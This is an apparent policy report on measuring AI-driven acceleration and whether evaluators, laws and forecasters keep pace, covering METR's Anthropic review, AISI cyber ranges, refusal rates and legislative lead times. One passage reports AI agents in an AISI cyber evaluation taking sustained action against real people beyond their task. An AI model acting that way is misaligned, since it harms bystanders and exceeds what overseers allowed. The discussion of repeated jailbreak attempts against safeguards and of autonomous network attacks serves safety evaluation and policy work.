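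In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have meant any help from AI, including help too small to change the index's trend, or the situation may have changed within weeks. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because an index is better evidence than a remark in an interview. The comparison with Anthropic also shows that AI's share of the code is a poor measure of acceleration, since AI wrote most of the code at both companies but only one reported that its models were improving much faster as a result.

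Epoch AI tracks the best public model from any developer. In September 2026 it estimated that the top ECI score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Such a steady rate would be hard to reconcile with an industry-wide doubling of the pace in October 2025. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which was above the earlier trend and beat the previous record by five points. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, and one model is not enough to tell whether the rate has changed or the score has made a one-time jump.

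These readings conflict with METR's less than they seem to. Epoch's index covers the whole industry, for which METR's own figure was only 1.4, and faster progress inside a company affects public scores only once the company releases the models. On this evidence, Anthropic has probably sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3, but the case for a similar change across the industry is much weaker.

### A threshold that outsiders could compute

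Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold that does not depend on a company's own judgement. It applies when a model improves on its predecessor at least five times as fast as the earlier trend, over at least three months. The rate for model n is

r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)

where C is the capability score and t the release date. The threshold is crossed if r / r₀ ≥ 5, with r₀ as the slope of the trend in a fixed period such as 2024. The period has to be fixed because a baseline that moved forward would absorb each acceleration, and steady speeding-up might never show. If a company releases models less than three months apart, the comparison goes back to an earlier one. This is why the Mythos calculation starts from Opus 4.5 and skips Opus 4.6, which was only 61 days older. With the first baseline in the table, the result is 2.66, well below 5.

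The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy, which refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that this can match the extra progress from Anthropic's doubling if "several" means three. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the normal rate produces 24, so each adds 12 months of progress beyond the usual. OpenAI's version requires that extra progress in a shorter time, so it takes more capable AI to trigger. Google DeepMind's policy mentions only progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either version.

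The equivalence holds only for a single year. A developer that permanently doubled its pace would gain an extra year of progress every year without ever crossing the common threshold of 5. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also below 5, even at its upper end of 3. Anterola and colleagues intend their figure as a minimum that all three companies have implicitly accepted, and would leave each free to adopt a stricter one. The figure is easy to defend as a minimum, but a regulator who relied on it alone would have received no warning in 2026.

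The warning also comes late. A new model's score reflects the help that older models gave in building it. By the time anyone can calculate r, the new model is available to speed up the next round, so the current rate is probably already higher. Using release dates adds to the delay. Anterola and colleagues would prefer the date on which a model became available inside the company, but that date is seldom public. They also warn that a company could postpone a release to stay under the limit. METR had the internal dates for Anthropic, but an outsider applying the formula would not.

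Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause, because the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons grow with capability. A rule based on this part of their proposal would help with the current dispute because it would not depend on METR's uncertain 80% figure.

### Evidence that would help rivals

Under their agreement, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR could say whether important findings depended on redacted material, and most did. It published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Mowshowitz notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for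 the next year, but readers cannot check the analysis behind that finding.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa quotes him admitting that the redactions made the work harder to check, and arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The second reason is also a safety argument. If METR had published which uses of AI speed up research most, competitors could have copied them, and a review meant to improve understanding of risk would have raised capability at other laboratories.

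A company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell from the redacted text which motive Anthropic had. While METR was writing, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. That gave it a reason to guard its methods. It is less clear that it had a reason to bias the headline number, since investors may like fast progress and regulators may not.

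Specialists underestimated the acceleration because Anthropic kept the clearest data private. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many specialists were surprised, including METR's own team. Outside specialists still know METR's conclusion but few of the reasons for it, and METR thinks readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

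Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A government could read the full assessment, and keeping it secret from OpenAI and Google would answer McCandlish's objection. The government would still need people who could interpret evidence that left researchers at both METR and Anthropic uncertain after eleven weeks.

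## A public institute's tests and how long they last

A government that can't read a company's internal records can still test its models. The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 partly for this purpose. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating models before release. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI has built increasingly hard tests of hacking ability since 2023 to keep up with the models. In 2026, models caught up with the hardest of these tests the first time they tried it.

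### From a weak network to a hardened one

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack without human help. It demands more than a single puzzle because the model has to plan and keep going over many steps. The Decoder reports that one of AISI's early ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, only a month after the model's launch (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

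| Range | Simulated network | First success reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended | April 2026 | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small, undefended | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted way in | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

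AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage to break in, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

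The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with an ordinary ChatGPT account. It is more relevant to what might happen if somebody stole the model or got past its safeguards, though a company with staff watching its network might still stop the attack. The setup error is a bigger problem, because it leaves some doubt about whether the models could have beaten the network as AISI designed it. AISI could settle that by repeating the test without the error.

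Results from Irregular, a private evaluator, also suggest that some networks would resist attack for longer. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a variety of targets but never succeeded against fully hardened ones. It scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the models have improved at breaking in but hardly at all at staying hidden, a test range without defenders will exaggerate how much more dangerous they have become.

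Even with these reservations, the change since spring is large. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI found in April that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. By mid-November, two models had compromised a hardened network in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

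### The life of a test

De Zoete's remark suggests a way to measure whether an evaluator is ahead. Let F be the date on which it first uses a test, and S the date on which models saturate the test, meaning that they succeed so often that a better model could hardly score higher. The life of the test is

T = S − F

With a long-lived test, an evaluator can watch models approach a dangerous capability and warn people before any model reaches it. If models pass the test the first time it is used, the evaluator learns about the capability only once a model has it, so the lead time is zero at best.

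For Zero Energy, T is roughly zero. De Zoete wrote that the models "blew through" AISI's new tests the first time the institute ran them, and AISI needed only four days, from 10 to 13 November, to test GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's May post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives no date of first use for either of the two older ranges, so their lives can't be calculated from it. Publishing that date for every test would take the institute almost no effort and would let outsiders check its lead.

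S also depends on the success rate at which the evaluator considers a test expired. The Last Ones expired in April if one success is enough, but had not expired by May if models have to succeed in 90% of runs, since the best model then managed 60%. Both dates are worth recording, because the first success is the warning and a rate near 100% means the test no longer separates good models from better ones. A range is most informative between those two points. Zero Energy had no such period in AISI's results, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run.

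T can be misleading if people treat it as a target. An institute could make its tests last for years by setting tasks far too hard for any current model, but it would learn nothing from them in the meantime. Its tests would also seem to last longer if companies stopped giving it their best models.

### A forecast that expired early

AISI's other main measure is a suite of narrower hacking tasks, from which it calculates a time horizon at 80% success, much as METR does for software. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold a year.

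A suite like this is nearly used up once the horizon reaches its longest task. If that task takes L hours, the current horizon is h and the doubling time is d, the suite should last for another

d × log₂(L / h)

AISI estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. Its longest task takes 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings. Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, so on the 4.7-month trend the suite should have lasted 26 months, until late 2027. It reached its limit by May 2026, less than eight months after the model's release. Other models may have been better at hacking than Sonnet 4.5 at the time, but even with a starting horizon of one hour, the suite should have lasted about 17 months.

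Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed far above the earlier trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend. This was partly because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or longer and few timings of human experts on them, and because Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The earlier estimate had been stable. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's figure for software was similar, at 4.2 months. But these checks test how well an estimate fits past results, not whether the trend will continue.

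AISI had already limited the models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, whereas it allowed up to 100 million on the ranges. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit makes old and new models comparable and keeps the suite useful for longer, but it also means the horizon understates what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

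### What saturation costs an evaluator

The institute detected the change within months, and the warning reached people who could act on it. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells every organisation that the latest models change its risk calculus. This is a good result for a public evaluator, and even a test that saturates at first use can produce it.

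AISI may be able to say less about the next model. If that model also succeeds in all 12 runs, it may be slightly better than GPT-6.2 Astra or ten times better. Twelve successes don't establish near-perfect reliability either, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

The time and cost of the runs can still show some differences between models that always succeed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did, but GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less. Time and money matter to attackers too, so AISI could go on ranking models by them for a while. But a model may finish sooner because its developer runs it on faster chips, or cost less because the developer has cut its price, without being any better at hacking.

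Rankings become unreliable well before a test is fully saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored at opposite ends of the scale on Zero Energy, but averaged 94% and 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that sceptics often argued that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability if both models are close to the maximum.

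Small samples make models hard to compare, even on a test with plenty of room for higher scores. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 runs of 10 and GPT-5.5 in 3. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI also hasn't published Zero Energy results for Anthropic or Google models, though it expects to test other companies' models later. So the hardest public test of hacking can't yet show which company's model is the most dangerous.

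AISI plans to add new ranges and active defences. Active defences would probably make the tests harder than another hardened network would, because the models would have to avoid detection as well as break in.

### Are safeguards catching up?

Zero Energy cannot show how well the safeguards work, because AISI switched them off. The most direct figures come from the developer, OpenAI. It reports that in its tests of attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra, a nearly fivefold drop.

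This is progress on safeguards, provided that OpenAI's tests resemble what attackers try. Whether it reduces the danger depends on how much harm each successful request can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, so the help that attackers still get may be more than five times as harmful as before. If so, the expected harm has risen even though the refusal rate improved.

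Attackers can also rephrase a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that figure would be over 99%. In practice the attempts are not independent, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and has extended its monitoring of them. A long attack may also need many answers in a row, in which case a single refusal could stop it. Refusal rates don't measure these effects, so a better test would have experts spend weeks trying to complete an entire attack with the safeguards on.

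Even good safeguards on a closed model help only until somebody releases the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. Although refusal rates have been rising, defenders now have two or three months less before open models catch up.

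### Access, staff and money

AISI has no legal power to demand access to the models it evaluates. It relies on the companies' goodwill, an arrangement that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe as under threat. The EU AI Office is in a stronger legal position, since the AI Act lets the European Commission require access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and fine a company that refuses. But legal access is of little use without people who can build a test like Zero Energy, and AISI has recruited such people even though it pays less than the private sector.

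Evaluators don't need anyone's permission to test a model with published weights, and they can share the work. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a test of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, so the institutes could divide up much of the work of building tests, though more people would then know what is in them.

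Problems on the evaluator's side can also limit access. In August, AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, going well beyond their task. In response, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, AISI announced that most evaluation could resume, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of the runs. The pause was the right decision, but it meant the institute could not run its most important cyber tests for weeks. Evaluators will have to put more of their effort into containing models as the models become stronger.

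IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, a figure based on an earlier proposal for 184 staff. That is about $457,000 per person, including everything the staff would need. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, proposed $50–100 million. IFP expects that managing a response to automated AI research would take substantially more than $84 million.

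Little of that money would go on running tests. Twelve attempts at Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000. The main expense is the five months of skilled work it took to build the range. If every new range took five months to build and lasted two months before a model beat it, an institute with a single team would have no unbeaten range for three months out of every five. Three teams with staggered starts would close the gap. If new ranges last no time at all, as Zero Energy did, extra teams would help only if they built much harder ranges.

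To design harder tests, public institutes need to know what models are coming. IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size, and wants it to station staff inside the companies, where they could follow major research projects and models in internal use. METR learned how fast Anthropic was progressing largely from the scores of the company's unreleased models. With such information, a public institute could design its next range for the models that will exist when the range is finished.

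## Laws that take effect after the systems they were written for

AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, but a law can give an evaluator a right of access and let a government stop a release that the evaluator considers dangerous. Laws are also easy to date, since an observer can record when a government proposed a duty, when the duty applied and which models existed at each point. If the date of application counts as the date of readiness, these records give a lead time, and by that measure governments are months to years late on AI. It is harder to tell whether poor understanding of the risks caused the delay.

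### The EU AI Act and the models of its time

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses and imposed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model like GPT-3, released the year before, has no single intended purpose, and the proposal contained no rules for such models. The table lists the steps that followed alongside leading models and METR's estimates of their time horizons at 50% success.

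| Date | Step | Leading model and time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, about 9 seconds |
| December 2022 | Member states' version adds general-purpose AI | GPT-3.5, about 36 seconds |
| June 2023 | Parliament's version adds foundation models | GPT-4, about 5 minutes |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 18 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes |
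| July 2026 | Amendment postpones the high-risk duties | Above Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours or so |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and credit | Unknown |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI inside regulated products | Unknown |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the EU "scrambled" to fit generative models into the Act. That is a fair description of 2023, but member states had begun drafting rules for general-purpose AI in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Even so, the duties did not apply until August 2025, 51 months after the Act was proposed, and the longest time horizon grew roughly 900-fold in that time. The Commission can fine the developers of these models only from August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

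The content of the rules also became outdated. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. When negotiators agreed on that number in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so over time the threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. The Commission can change the number without a new law, so this part of the Act is easier to update than the rest.

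The longest delay has little to do with the speed of AI. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Yet the danger was familiar, and whether hiring software discriminates does not depend on AI's time horizon. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down women's applications. The duties on hiring software will apply more than nine years after that report.

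### What a delay of 18 months allows

American states have moved faster, at least on transparency. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), most of it applies from the start of 2027, but its annual independent audits, the first any state has required of frontier developers, don't begin until 2028.

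A delay in months means little unless one knows how much models improve in the meantime. If the time horizon doubles every d months, a delay of m months lets it grow by a factor of

2^(m/d)

Over 18 months, METR's original doubling time of seven months gives about sixfold growth (2^(18/7)), while the newest figure of 3.6 months gives 32-fold growth (2⁵).

| Delay | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
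|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, signature to effect | 3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| EU general-purpose duties, entry into force to application | 12 | 3.3 | 10 |
| RAISE Act, signature to effect | 12 | 3.3 | 10 |
| SB 315, signature to audits | about 18 | 5.9 | 32 |

In November 2026, the best models could finish about a working week's worth of well-specified work. Eighteen months later, they would manage six weeks' worth if this horizon doubled every seven months, the old rate, and more than seven months' worth if it doubled every 3.6 months, the new rate. At the new rate, a legislature willing to accept sixfold growth before its law applied would have to cut the delay from eighteen months to about nine. Nobody knows whether the new rate will last, but the old rate already underestimated growth during the EU's twelve-month wait. The horizon grew more than sevenfold between the models in the table for August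 2024 and August 2025.

These factors measure how much capability grows before a duty applies, not how outdated the duty will be by then. A general duty to submit to audits stays relevant because an Illinois auditor in 2028 will examine the models and practices of 2028. But a rule that names a specific test or a fixed amount of computing power can be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

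Legal scholars call law's tendency to change more slowly than technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, who helped popularise the term in a 2011 book, argued that many laws assume technology stands still, and that the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower. The usual conclusion is that governments should start earlier.

Under the Collingridge dilemma, people know least about a technology while it is easiest to steer, so starting earlier may not help. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge mainly advised choosing policies that people can easily correct once they turn out to be wrong, rather than trying to forecast better. A reporting duty fits this advice fairly well, since a legislature can drop it if the reports prove useless. A rule that pushes an industry towards one kind of model or one set of tests is harder to undo.

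In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that in the years Congress can take to act, AI can go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He still thinks it was right not to pass detailed safety rules in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, he argues, so such rules might have created paperwork and missed the main risks. He defends Anthropic's decision to support transparency laws instead, to gather evidence for better-targeted rules later.

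Amodei believes the time has come for outside experts to test models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), largely because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He also wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft. But he says that policy should address "the dangers that are emerging today" and that stricter rules can wait, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of the delay. If a law takes a year to pass and another 18 months to apply, a law designed for today's dangers will apply to models two and a half years newer. He does propose laying foundations for a faster response, which would help if they included powers the government could use without another vote.

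His company also has a stake in the answer. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

### Does a late law show poor understanding?

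California first considered a stricter bill. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required outside audits of the largest models from January 2026. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed their report. The lag reflects a judgement that the evidence was thin, which a well-informed government could reasonably make. But it also delayed mandatory audits, which Illinois will be the first state to require, two years after California would have.

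The EU made the opposite choice. It proposed a comprehensive law in 2021, earlier than almost anyone. The proposal left out general-purpose models, which soon dominated the field, so the EU's early start reflected little foresight about them.

Legislating before the measurements exist also causes delays. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which the government would evaluate models for severe risks and track recursive self-improvement. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the framework provision by provision and finds that it never defines "severe risk" and that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Khan cites as a warning a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A lead-time record that used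 the date of passage would wrongly count Congress as ready in 2022.

Other critics doubt that detailed rules can work at all. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He wants the government to license competing private verifiers and hold them accountable for results. That might keep the tests current, but if developers can choose their verifier, verifiers have a reason to be lenient, and the government would need enough expertise to notice. Industry groups object to the audits themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which represents technology companies, warning that audits could expose trade secrets. This is a real drawback,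 but it doesn't depend on how fast Congress moves.

Economists split the delay in government policy into the time to recognise a problem, the time to decide on a response and the time for the response to take effect. Only the first is mainly about understanding, and in Congress it was short. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that Trump administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls those seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject.

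Progress then slowed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If Congress passed a bill in June 2027 and most of it applied 18 months later, in December 2028, that would be 32 months after the Mythos announcement. Lawmakers spent fewer than four of those months recognising the problem and introducing a bill, so the total would mostly reflect how Congress works rather than what its members know.

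However, the delay could be measured from an earlier date. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) writes that he had been hearing about an existential threat from AI for years and was "not sure everyone in Congress" had been learning about it. On that view, Congress needed years to recognise the danger and acted only once a model had demonstrated part of it.

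### What the federal proposals would let the government learn and block

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

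| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What developers must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Government safety standards, before internal or external use |
| What the government can stop | Models it finds dangerous | Any advanced model it has not approved | Models it finds unacceptably dangerous, and growth in capability beyond set bounds |

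The government would learn the most under the SAFE AI Act. Government evaluators would see models before companies used them internally, which matters because automated AI research happens before any public release. METR's findings at Anthropic depended on similar access, but unlike the government under the Act, METR had no power to act on what it found.

The MONITOR Act would give the government the strongest position when it is unsure about a model. A licensing rule keeps a model that nobody understands unreleased until somebody does, whereas a power to block lets the model out unless the government can make a case against it in time. OpenAI's June framework would have favored release even more. Khan points out that its evaluator could not block a release at all, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Under licensing, developers and their customers would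 have to wait when understanding is slow, even for harmless models, so it works only if the regulator has enough staff to keep the wait short.

The proposals have also changed how they treat state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Keeping stronger state laws in force avoids the gap that worries Khan, in which a new federal law immediately overrides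 SB 53 but relies on tests that don't exist yet.

Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act addresses the pace of development directly. It would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Act comes closest to making Muehlhauser and Salamon's idea enforceable, but CAISI would still have to choose a scale for measuring capability. A limit of 15 ECI points a year and a limit of one doubling of the time horizon every seven months could permit very different models. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to audit, but they would not stop a company from improving its algorithms.

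The White House is acting sooner than Congress. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, at least a year before Illinois's audits begin. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. Counting only statutes therefore makes the US government seem to act later than it does, although a future president could drop these arrangements more easily than a law.

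Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately receive emergency power to halt models. For much of that period, the secretary could stop a dangerous model but would not yet have the Act's full testing regime to identify one.

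## Forecasters whose predictions can be checked against events

Lawmakers could plan around an 18-month delay if they knew which capabilities would arrive in the meantime. Outsiders can check foresight more directly than any other part of risk understanding, because if a forecast gives a date and a probability, its error can be measured once the date has passed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has collected such forecasts about AI since 2022 from experts in the relevant fields and from superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events.

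### Scoring a forecast

FRI scores probabilities with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For a single yes-or-no question this is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 5% to an event that happens scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. Answering 50% always scores 0.25.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The expected Brier score is

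q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p = q, so both exaggeration and excessive caution worsen the score on average. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that large prizes for the top performers can undermine the incentive to report honestly, because an extreme forecast may then be the best way to win.

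One bad score is weak evidence of poor foresight. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of twenty events should expect about one of them to happen. If one does, the forecaster will score 0.9025 on it, even if all twenty judgements were sound, but will average an excellent 0.0475 across the twenty. Judging a forecaster's foresight therefore takes many questions, or a few misses that share a pattern.

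### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks their forecasts on the 38 questions that have since resolved.

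Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
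| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scoring each of these as a yes-or-no forecast gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions favored such algorithms because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat extending the trend. A regulator who wants to predict next year's benchmark scores may do as well by extending the current trend as by asking a panel of forecasters.

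### The virology result

A later FRI survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

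Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, more than five years earlier than they expected. This is a worse mistake than failing to predict an Olympiad medal, because the experts had associated the result with a fivefold rise in risk. A health agency that relied on their forecasts would have thought it had years to prepare when it had months at most.

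### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025, FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy et al.). About 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public answer the same questions.

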